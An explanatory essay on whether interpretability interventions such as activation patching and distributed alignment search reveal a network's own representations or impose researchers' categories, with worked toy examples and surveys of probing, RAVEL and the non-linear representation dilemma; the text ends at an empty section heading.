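# Do interpretability interventions reveal a network's own representations or impose human categories?

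## The question and the ideas it rests on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a training procedure, and training sets the network's parameters. Because nobody designs the network's internal workings directly, researchers have to find out by experiment how it reaches its answers. One common kind of experiment alters part of the network's internal state while it runs and records how the output changes.

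A network that does arithmetic outputs 16 when given "2 * (3 + 5) =" and 9 when given "3 * (2 + 1) =". A researcher suspects that the network internally holds the value of the bracket before multiplying. To test this, the researcher runs the first problem again and, at one chosen point, replaces part of the internal state with the same part saved from the second problem. The output becomes 6.

The output of 6 is 2 * (2 + 1), the multiplier of the first problem applied to the bracket of the second. If the replaced part had nothing to do with the calculation, the output would have stayed at 16, the first problem's answer. If it held the finished answer, the output would have changed to 9, the second problem's answer. The result also counts against a rival account, in which the network multiplies out the bracket, computing 2 * 3 and 2 * 5 and adding the products. In that case, replacing one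 or both products with the matching ones from the second problem, 3 * 2 and 3 * 1, would give 16 or 9, never 6.

This is decent evidence that the network stores the inner sum, but it comes from only one pair of problems, and the swap should work for any pair. The replaced part might hold the 2 and the 1 separately, to be added later, which would also give 6. The swap might also have activated a mechanism that the network doesn't use on ordinary problems. Finally, the researcher's label, "inner sum", could be too narrow even though it has passed every test so far. Every bracket tested contained an addition, but the network's variable might be the value of the bracket however it is computed, which would also cover 2 * (9 − 4).

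Researchers disagree about how much of the structure that intervention experiments find is faithful and how much is imposed. Structure is faithful if the network itself computes with it on ordinary inputs, and imposed if it comes from the method, the labels or the researcher's hypothesis.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

For a given input, each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers called its activation, which in a large language model has thousands of entries. In the simplest picture, the upstream part of the network turns the input into the activation, and the downstream part turns the activation into the output. Any information about the input that the downstream part uses must therefore be in the activation in some form.

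A concept is a human-defined property that a researcher looks for inside a network, such as the country a city is in. A concept usually doesn't have a neuron to itself because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, training tends to produce encodings that overlap and spread over many neurons. Researchers usually assume instead that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple version in which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. A set of directions spans a subspace, which may or may not line up with individual neurons.

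Suppose, for example, that a toy layer has only two neurons, and that the inner sum is the total of their activations and the multiplier is the first activation minus the second. For 2 * (3 + 5), the activations are then (5, 3), with total 8 and difference 2. For 3 * (2 + 1), they are (3, 0), with total 3 and difference 3. The direction "first plus second" gives the inner sum in both cases, but neither neuron alone does.

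The hypothesis that concepts lie along straight directions could be wrong in some cases. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no straight direction captures, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

### Why researchers moved from probes to interventions

The older way to look for a concept in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations, while the network stays frozen. Researchers run many labelled inputs through the network, collect the activations, fit the classifier and test it on inputs it has not seen. If it does well, researchers using the standard framework described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the concept. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues in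 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and showed that many properties could be extracted from activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

Finding information with a probe did not show what the network does with it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent when those vectors were random. An activation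 can therefore contain information just because it was present in the word vectors and nothing removed it.

The next step is to remove the information and see whether the network's behavior changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT and found that how well a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

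Newer models show the same gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the probe's direction into finer features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained without concept labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Then they removed features in groups:

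- Features that weighed heavily in the probe, and to which the model's answer was also sensitive, flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many went.
- Features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6 percent.
- Random features flipped 1 percent.

Over five repetitions, the gap between the shared features and the probe's own was narrower, roughly 10 percent versus 6 percent, so intervening on the features that matter mainly to the probe still has a weak effect.

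Part of the reason may be that most directions have very little effect on the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested four language models on 50 concepts and found that the output is sensitive to a few dozen directions at a time, around 1 percent of those available, and that these directions change with the context. Nothing in an ordinary probe's training favors them. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to the sensitive directions, the probes lost only 3 percent of their accuracy at detecting a concept. The same probes became 17 to 118 percent better, depending on the model, at steering, which means pushing an activation along a direction to bring the concept out in the output.

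### Interchange interventions and high-level causal models

The swap in the arithmetic example is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The base is the input whose run the researcher alters, here 2 * (3 + 5), and the source is the input that supplies the replacement, 3 * (2 + 1).

In the toy layer, swapping whole neurons gives the wrong output. Replacing the base's first number with the source's makes the activation (3, 3), with total 6 and difference 0, so the downstream part outputs 0. Replacing the second number instead makes it (5, 0), and the output is 25. Swapping along the direction for the inner sum takes the total from the source and keeps the difference from the base. The only pair of numbers with total 3 and difference 2 is (2.5, 0.5), so the downstream part outputs 2 * 3 = 6. A researcher with a real network does not know the right direction in advance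 and usually trains an intervention to find it.

The activation (2.5, 0.5) combines the total from one input with the difference from another, and perhaps no real input produces that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside the range that a network produces by itself.

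Interpreting the network's output of 6 requires a prediction from a high-level causal model. This model is the researcher's hypothesis about the algorithm, written as variables and the rules that connect them. For the arithmetic task, the variables could be a multiplier, two addends, an inner sum and an answer. One rule sets the inner sum to the total of the addends, and another sets the answer to the multiplier times the inner sum. To intervene on this model, the researcher replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If the inner sum is fixed at 3 for the input 2 * (3 + 5), the model's answer is 6, which matches the network's output after the swap. When the results of interventions on the network and the high-level causal model match in this way in every case, the relation between them is called causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as an account of what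 it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm.

The researcher specifies the variables before the experiment begins. An interchange intervention can show that a variable such as "inner sum" fits badly, but it does not generate an alternative such as "value of the bracket".

### When an internal state represents something

In machine learning "representation" is often just another word for activation, and in that sense every network represents everything that its activations correlate with. Explanations of behaviour need more than that. The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions with wide support in the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property, on this account, when:

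1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. it is possible for the activation to be wrong about the property for a given input.

Probes can test whether an activation meets the information criterion. If Z is the property and h is the activation, the information that h carries about Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the drop in uncertainty about Z from seeing h. A probe's expected cross-entropy error cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that error is a lower bound on the information, and a smaller error gives a higher bound.

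Harding tests whether a system uses information about a property by changing an activation so that it carries less of that information, leaving it otherwise alone, and seeing whether the system does its task worse. It is hard to confirm that the information has been reduced, because nobody knows how the downstream part of the system decodes it. Harding therefore requires the information to fall for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for that decoding, such as every accurate linear probe that is no larger than necessary. It is also hard to leave the rest of the activation alone, because a single activation carries information about many properties. In "The man with the children waves at us", an edit meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also damage information about the grammar of the sentence. A wrong verb form would then be little evidence that the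 system uses the information about number.

An account of representation should allow for error so that it can explain failures as well as successes. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation would be that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if a state can represent something false. In the arithmetic case, suppose the network answers 14 to 2 * (3 + 5). If the subspace for the inner sum holds a 7 on that run, we can trace the mistake to that subspace.

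Correlation alone is not enough for this. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the scene. The visual system still carries as much information about where things are as before, yet the person reaches the wrong way. They also point out that correlation does not settle what is represented. A cell in the visual cortex that fires at the border of light and dark correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so by that standard it represents all of them at once.

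Harding defines the criteria relative to a given task and offers them as building blocks for a theory. Other philosophers dispute the details. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the possibility of error out of its criteria.

### Three claims that run together

When a swap works, people tend to say that the network "represents" or "encodes" the concept. They could be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

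The weakest claim, about control, is that the intervention changes the output in a particular way on the inputs the researcher tried. The change from 16 to 6 establishes this for one pair, and similar results on a few thousand more pairs would establish it well.

A stronger claim is that the network relies on this variable when nobody is intervening. Being able to control the network's behaviour through the variable does not establish this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a steering direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may mix several concepts, that other directions may work equally well, and that it may act through a shortcut that has little to do with how the model normally comes to refuse. They also argue that a component whose swap is sufficient to change a behaviour may not be necessary for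 it, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the variable is the network's own category, not just one that fits it. Even if a network relies on a certain subspace for every problem it solves, the researcher could be wrong about what that subspace represents. For example, "inner sum" and "value of the bracket" predict the same result for every swap between problems with additions in the brackets. Telling them apart requires different inputs, and a researcher has to think of the alternative before choosing those inputs. There may also be no good word for what the network tracks. Joshi and colleagues warn that looking for human-like patterns can project human concepts onto alien structure. They compare this with topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents, where labels gave meaning to arbitrary clusters of words.

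Interpretability papers often seem to move from one claim to a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors surely use loosely, so it is a better measure of loose wording than of false findings.

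Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped develop interchange interventions for neural networks, argued in 2026 that such methods have located high-level concepts in networks and made the networks easier to control. But Potts warned that researchers may still be imposing a human perspective, and that what they have learned may be useful for control without reflecting how the networks actually work. Potts also described how this could happen unnoticed. Interchange interventions need matched pairs of inputs, and a problem like (1 + 2) * (3 + 5) has two inner sums, so it is unclear what swapping "the" inner sum should do. It is easier to test only on problems that suit the hypothesis, but this biases the test in its favour. Potts still thinks the modular organisation that these swaps repeatedly find is part of why large models can solve hard problems they have not seen before.

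## How distributed alignment search learns an intervention

In the toy layer, the direction for the inner sum was easy to see. A real layer has thousands of neurons and far too many directions to try one by one, so researchers train an intervention to find a suitable direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier studies searched groups of neurons by brute force, assuming that each variable has its own neurons. DAS learns a rotation of the activation into new coordinates, so a variable can lie along any set of directions.

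### From a hypothesis to training pairs

The original experiment used hierarchical equality, a task from cognitive psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches.

To use DAS, the researcher first writes down a high-level causal model. The natural model for this task has a variable "left equality", which records whether the first two objects match, and a variable "right equality", which does the same for the other two. Its output is True when the two variables have the same value. The researcher also picks the site to intervene on, which is a layer (and, in a language model, a position in the text), and decides how many dimensions each variable gets.

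The next step is to build pairs of base and source inputs and work out what each swap should output. Let the base be (A, A, B, B) and the source (C, D, E, F). The correct answer for both is True. If left equality takes its value from the source, it becomes False while right equality stays True, so the high-level causal model outputs False, which is the counterfactual label for the pair. Leaving the activation alone or replacing all of it would give True, so a swap has to separate left equality from right equality to get False.

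The high-level causal model computes the labels for the pairs, so nobody has to label them by hand. Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training pairs for each hypothesis this way. The labels come entirely from the hypothesis, not from the network.

### The swap

Suppose that one variable gets k dimensions. Let R be a matrix with k rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. If b is the base's activation and s is the source's, then Rb lists the base's coordinates in the chosen subspace and Rs lists the source's. The intervention replaces b with

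b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The bracket is the difference between source and base inside the subspace, and Rᵀ turns that difference back into a change in the neurons.

Take a layer with two neurons, a single direction (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (1, 2) and a source activation of (4, −1):

1. The base's coordinate along the direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
2. The source's coordinate is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.6.
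3. The difference is −0.6, and −0.6 times the direction is (−0.36, −0.48).
4. Adding this to the base gives the new activation, (0.64, 1.52).

The new activation has the source's coordinate along the direction, since 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1.52 = 1.6. It keeps the base's coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), which is −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 for the base and −0.512 + 0.912 = 0.4 for the new activation. The source's perpendicular coordinate, −3.8, has no effect on the result.

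### Training the rotation

The network's weights stay frozen, and R is the only thing that changes in training. For each pair, the network runs on the base input with the altered activation and assigns a probability to every possible output. The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the counterfactual label y*:

Loss(R) = − Σ log p(y* | base, source, R)

The sum runs over all the training pairs. Gradient descent computes how a small turn of the directions in R would change the loss, then turns them to lower it. If the high-level causal model has two variables, each gets its own subspace at right angles to the other's, and a pair can have two sources.

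With two neurons and one direction, the search has to find only one angle. In the toy layer from the arithmetic example, the base 2 * (3 + 5) had the activation (5, 3), the source 3 * (2 + 1) had (3, 0), and the counterfactual answer was 6. After a swap along a direction at 30 degrees, the downstream part outputs about 2.9, and at 60 degrees it outputs about 10.2. At 45 degrees, the direction is "first plus second" and the output is exactly 6.

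Another direction, at about 161 degrees, also gives 6, but only by coincidence. A swap along it produces a total of about 7.4 and a difference of about 0.81, which multiply to 6. With a second source, 1 * (4 + 2), the answer should be 12. The 45-degree direction gives 12, while the 161-degree direction gives about 3. DAS therefore needs many varied pairs, and a layer with thousands of neurons has far more directions that could give the right answer by coincidence than a layer with two.

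The new values also have to come from a real source input, so DAS training can choose only the directions. *ReFT* (2024) presents a fine-tuning method that uses almost the same formula but replaces Rs with values that a small trained function computes from the base's own activation. The edit adapts a frozen language model to new tasks, and it almost always outperformed other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. So an edit to a small subspace can add a lot of behaviour when training is free to choose the values.

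After training, the researcher runs the intervention on held-out pairs and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network's output equals the counterfactual label. An IIA of 100 percent over all possible pairs means the high-level causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers treat a lower score as a measure of how closely the model approximates one.

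The score depends on which pairs the researcher draws. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by defining IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions. Suppose the source and base have the same left equality in half of the pairs. Swapping it in those pairs should not change the output, so an intervention with no effect would score 50 percent.

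### The founding result

The 2023 experiment used a small network with three layers, each with 16 neurons in one version. Every object was a random vector. The network answered all the test questions correctly, including ones about objects that were not in its training data.

In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent for the hypothesis with both equalities. A brute-force search over blocks of adjacent neurons reached at most 60 percent. An alignment that took the learned rotation and assigned each direction to a single neuron reached 73 percent, so the brute-force search clearly missed better options. The paper also prints the same row of brute-force scores for a second, unrelated task, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The comparison still suggests that the variables are spread over several neurons, but the exact gap is unreliable.

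The 100 percent IIA was measured on training pairs and is the best of three runs. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 256 entries and there were 640,000 pairs. However, each variable was given 8 of the layer's 16 dimensions, so together they filled the layer. IIA was 97 percent with two dimensions per variable and 88 percent with one.

Geiger and colleagues compared this hypothesis with two others that also solve the task. When the only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, the first-layer IIA stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. When the only variable was left equality, the IIA reached 99 percent in a larger version of the network. This second alternative is compatible with the winning hypothesis, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one.

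### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. Trying every subspace size by hand was impractical for a model this large, so their version, Boundless DAS, learns the size too. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its new value comes from the source rather than the base. During training the weights move towards 0 or 1, until each coordinate is either in the subspace or out of it. In successful runs, a variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

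Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca whether a price falls within a given range. If the range is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, for example, Alpaca should answer "Yes" to 3.50 and "No" to 9.50. It was right 85 percent of the time. They wrote four high-level causal models that each solve the task perfectly, then searched for the models' variables in 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each position from the price onward.

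| Variable in the high-level causal model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds. Each figure is the best over many sites and three runs, which inflates the scores of all four hypotheses but can't easily explain why two of them did so much better than the others. A stronger objection is that the search covered only positions from the price onward. Alpaca can attend to the earlier text, so it may use the range without copying it forward. The low score for the range is therefore evidence only against a copy at those positions.

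The 90 percent is also higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself. On 1,000 problems that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the two-bound hypothesis was still 71 percent, which they take as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those problems but narrowly misses the answer. They may be right, but the rotation was trained to produce correct answers, so some of this success could come from the rotation.

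They also checked that the alignment carried over to changed prompts and compared it with an untrained network.

### Changing one attribute and sparing the rest

A swap can change the intended attribute but also change others. If an intervention on a city's country also changes its language, the subspace encodes more than the country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this problem, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One test takes the network's representation of Tokyo's country and inserts it while the network processes a prompt about Paris.

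The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the source's value, so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged, so that the model still gives French as the language of Paris. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two.

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. In Llama2-7B, the subspace it found for "country" had a Cause score of 84 percent and an Iso score of 30 percent on cities absent from training. Intervening on that subspace usually changed a city's country as intended, but it usually changed the city's other attributes too. When Huang and colleagues added the Iso requirement to the loss, Cause fell to 66 percent and Iso rose to 83 percent. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the researchers' choice of loss.

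An intervention that does nothing averages nearly 50, because it scores nearly 100 on Iso and about 0 on Cause. By comparison, ordinary DAS averaged 56.5 across all entity types when tested on new entities, and the version with the Iso requirement averaged 60.1. DAS is still hard to beat here, since the newer method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trailed it in all six of that paper's RAVEL comparisons.

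Scoring by Iso also assumes that the attributes ought to be separable. If Llama2-7B worked out a city's language from its country, a faithful swap of the country would change the language too, and this would be scored as an error. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried. On new prompts, adding the Iso requirement raised the Iso score for language from 28 to 90 percent but lowered the Cause score from 54 to 20 percent. They allow that some attributes may be inseparable in the model, and regard that as a finding about how it organises knowledge. If so, the researchers' categories did not fully fit the network's own representations.

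### Where the researcher's choices enter

Training finds the directions, but people make most of the other decisions:

- They choose the variables, and DAS tests only those. For RAVEL's cities, the high-level causal model in *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, has separate variables for country, continent and language, and none of them depends on another.
- They fix the labels. The high-level causal model determines the right output after every swap, and also what each internal state is supposed to mean. Geiger and colleagues describe this second step as a stipulation: whatever activation an input produces gets the value that the high-level causal model computes for that input. The swaps then test whether the stipulation holds up.
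- They select the pairs. Wu and colleagues left out price ranges that were very narrow or very wide, because Alpaca made mistakes on them. Huang and colleagues kept the 800 cities that Llama2-7B knew best, out of 3,552.
- They decide where to look. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate intervention at every layer and position of its sentence templates, while Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of an entity's name. *HyperDAS* (2025) tries to automate the choice.
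- They set the size of the subspace, unless they use Boundless DAS. The multilingual study used one dimension throughout. Huang and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 2,048 out of 4,096, and found that larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

The loss is a choice as well, as the two versions of the "country" subspace show.

Some of these choices are harmless. Testing a hypothesis requires stating it first, and a hypothesis about the wrong variable can fail, as the one about the first object's identity did. The choices become a problem when several of them favour the same hypothesis, for example when the pairs include only cases where it and its rivals predict the same output.

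### What a high IIA establishes

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the common interpretation that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. The evidence usually supports only the narrower claim that, on pairs like those tested, moving the contents of one subspace from source to base changes the output as the high-level causal model predicts. The subspace must therefore carry information that distinguishes the relevant sources, and the downstream part of the network must respond to it. Steering cannot show this much because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, a steering vector can push an activation along a direction that never varies on real inputs. An interchange intervention along that direction would do nothing.

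A high IIA doesn't rule out other hypotheses. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100 percent would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

A high IIA also doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at the site. In the founding paper's second task, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT as it judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100 percent. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split, at up to 98 percent IIA, into parts that held the identities of the words. Swapping both words changes the relation between them, so the test for the relation succeeded even though the subspace seems to have held only the words' identities. In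 the hierarchical equality network, the same check found no trace of the first object's identity inside the subspace for left equality, which makes the equality result much stronger evidence than its IIA alone would.

IIA also doesn't measure how strongly an intervention acts. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the label's probability rises, even after the label is the network's top choice. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned swaps with replacing the whole activation, which involves no training. In one small model given a film review, swapping a single DAS direction at the last state before the output moved the log odds of "terrible" over "great" three times as far as replacing the whole activation did.

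Replacing part of an activation can have a larger effect than replacing all of it, because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up. If one direction moves the log odds by 12 and the rest moves them by −8, replacing the whole activation moves them by 4. DAS with a cross-entropy loss searches for the direction that moves them by 12. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. IIA can miss the excess because it measures only whether the right answer scored highest.

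A low IIA is hard to interpret for other reasons. The network may lack the variable, or it may encode the variable at a site nobody searched or in a form that no rotation captures. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic. In two versions of the model, the best interventions gave the exact counterfactual answer on 1.6 and 12.5 percent of held-out problems. DAS therefore can't make a network follow every hypothesis a researcher proposes, but this failure doesn't establish how the model keeps track of the carry.

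## What more flexible searches can find

When DAS misses a variable, researchers can give the search more freedom. One approach uses alignment maps that can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. Another uses a second network to pick the site and subspace for each pair of inputs. Both raise the scores, but a search with enough freedom can also score well when the network being studied doesn't represent the variable.

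### Any algorithm fits any network

An alignment map turns activations into new coordinates. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction only requires the map to be reversible, so that the researcher can turn the coordinates back into an activation after a swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what follows if any reversible map is allowed.

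Write h for an activation and φ for the map, so that φ(h) is the list of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates belong to a variable V. To swap V, the researcher computes φ(h) for the base and for the source, copies V's coordinates from the source's list into the base's, and applies the inverse map φ⁻¹. This gives an altered activation h′, from which the network carries on. The alignment is perfect if, for every base b and source s,

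N(h′) = A(b, V ← V(s))

The left side is the network's top answer after the swap. The right side is algorithm A's output on the base when V is set to its value on the source. If A has several variables, the equation must also hold when the researcher swaps several at once from different sources.

Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map always exists, given five assumptions. In symbols:

∀A ∀N ∃φ: IIA(A, N, φ) = 100%

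Here A is any algorithm for a task and N is any network that solves it. The map comes last in the statement, so it can depend on the algorithm it is supposed to test. Two algorithms that contradict each other about how the network works would each get their own map and a perfect IIA. So if there is no limit on the map, a perfect IIA is no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Philosophers have a similar worry about physical systems, which seem to implement any computation if the mapping is loose enough.

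### How plausible the assumptions are

The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and digital images. In theory, it fails for the hierarchical equality network, whose inputs are vectors of real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of those.

The network must also give different inputs different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have this property with probability one when their weights are still random, even though many of a network's operations can discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extended the result to trained models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that two prompts can share a final activation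 only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and that gradient descent almost surely never reaches that set. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts that shared a final activation.

There are exceptions, such as models with coarsely rounded weights. There is also a small gap between the two results, because Nikolaou and colleagues consider only the activations that prompts produce. When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof by Sutter and colleagues also requires the network to keep apart the activations that earlier swaps produce. There is no obvious reason why the network would fail to do this.

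The third assumption is that, at any layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it. Language models could violate this assumption because their last layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) looked for tokens that a model can never rank first. They found none in 7 language models and a few rare, noisy ones in 13 of 143 translation models. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) likewise concludes that the narrow last layer limits which probabilities a model can assign, but not which token can rank first.

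For a network that solves its task, this assumption holds almost automatically. If the network gets every input right, and every answer is right for some input, then ordinary inputs already supply an activation for each answer. The assumption would fail only if the algorithm, after a swap, gave an answer that no ordinary input produces.

The network also needs at least one neuron for each variable in the algorithm, in layers that follow the order of the computation, and a spare neuron in every layer. Any large model meets these requirements for the small algorithms that researchers test.

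Finally, the network has to solve the task. The map affects only runs with a swap, so on other runs the network's output must already match the algorithm's. This requirement matters less than it seems to, because IIA measures only what happens after swaps.

So instead of rejecting an assumption, it is better to reply that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that training on a limited set of examples would ever find it.

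### Why such a map exists

Suppose the toy layer from the arithmetic example only ever receives a few numbered problems, each with a different activation. Problem 1 is 2 * (3 + 5), and problem 2 is 3 * (2 + 1). The map sends problem 1's activation, (5, 3), to the new coordinates (1, 1), and problem 2's activation, (3, 0), to (2, 2). Either new coordinate alone then identifies the whole problem.

Let the first coordinate stand for the inner sum:

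1. Swapping it from problem 2 into problem 1 gives (2, 1). No problem produces this pair by itself, because each problem's two coordinates are equal.
2. The pair still records which problem was the source and which was the base. That is enough to work out that the answer should be 2 * (2 + 1) = 6.
3. The inverse map has to turn (2, 1) into some activation, and nothing dictates which. It can choose (6.25, 5.75), with total 12 and difference 0.5.
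4. The downstream part multiplies 12 by 0.5 and outputs 6.

On the rival account, the network multiplies out the bracket. If the first coordinate stands for the second product, swapping it should give 2 * 3 + 3 * 1 = 9. A different map sends (2, 1) to (3.25, 1.25), with total 4.5 and difference 2, and the network outputs 9. This account failed under the plain swap but passes when the researcher may use any map.

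The general proof works the same way. Even an infinite list of inputs takes up only a tiny part of the real numbers, so each input can have its own number in every coordinate. A swap between two different inputs then gives a combination that no input produces. By the third assumption, at least one activation leads to the answer that the algorithm predicts. Networks are continuous, so a small region around that activation leads to the same answer. The region contains enough activations for every combination to have its own, which keeps the map reversible. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinate to record earlier swaps.

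The map is in effect a lookup table that supplies the algorithm, while the network supplies a way to tell inputs apart and a way to trigger each answer. A rotation can't work this way, because once its directions are set, the same formula determines where it sends every combination.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions, which doesn't show where the network represents a variable, from a stricter kind of abstraction that assigns each variable its own block. Requiring separate blocks would not prevent the trick, because the maps in the theorem already give each variable its own block of new coordinates, and every block contains the entire input.

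### What trained maps achieve

To see how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, so each variable has to be located in particular neurons. The linear map is essentially the one in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, which splits the activation in two and, over several layers, adds a learned function of each half to the other. It is reversible because subtraction undoes each addition.

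They began with the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps they reproduced the pattern in the founding experiment, in which the equality variables were easy to find in the early layers and IIA fell sharply in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using only linear maps would have concluded that the third layer no longer holds the separate equalities in usable form.

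A second experiment is more informative because the researchers decided in advance which algorithm the network would use. The input contains three pairs of objects, and a, b and c stand for whether the first, second and third pair match. The network should answer True if a and b both hold or if b and c both hold. This is equivalent to b holding along with at least one of a and c, so there are two natural algorithms. One computes "a and b" and "b and c", while the other computes "b" and "a or c".

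Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables. Then they froze each network and tested it for both algorithms.

| Variables the network learned to hold | Variables tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | the same | about 100% | near 100% |
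| "a and b", "b and c" | "b", "a or c" | about 75% | near 100% |
| "b", "a or c" | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| "b", "a or c" | "a and b", "b and c" | about 65% | about 100% |

Each figure is the best of ten runs. The linear map identified the right algorithm in both networks, but the non-linear map did not distinguish between the two.

The near-perfect score in the second row must depend on information beyond the variables that the network learned to hold. If a and c are both false, then "a and b" and "b and c" are both false, whatever the value of b. If a swap now sets "a or c" to true, the answer should equal b, so a successful map has to use the value of b. It must have got that value from leftover information in the activation that the network didn't need to use in this way.

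Untrained networks show this more clearly. On hierarchical equality, the best of five runs with the most complex maps reached over 80 percent IIA in networks with random weights, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. These networks had learned nothing, so the equalities can't have been their own variables. The maps also worked on objects they had not seen in training, so they weren't lookup tables like the one in the proof. Each map is itself a network of several layers, and it most likely learned to compare the objects using the information the random layer passed on.

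### Language models that cannot do the task

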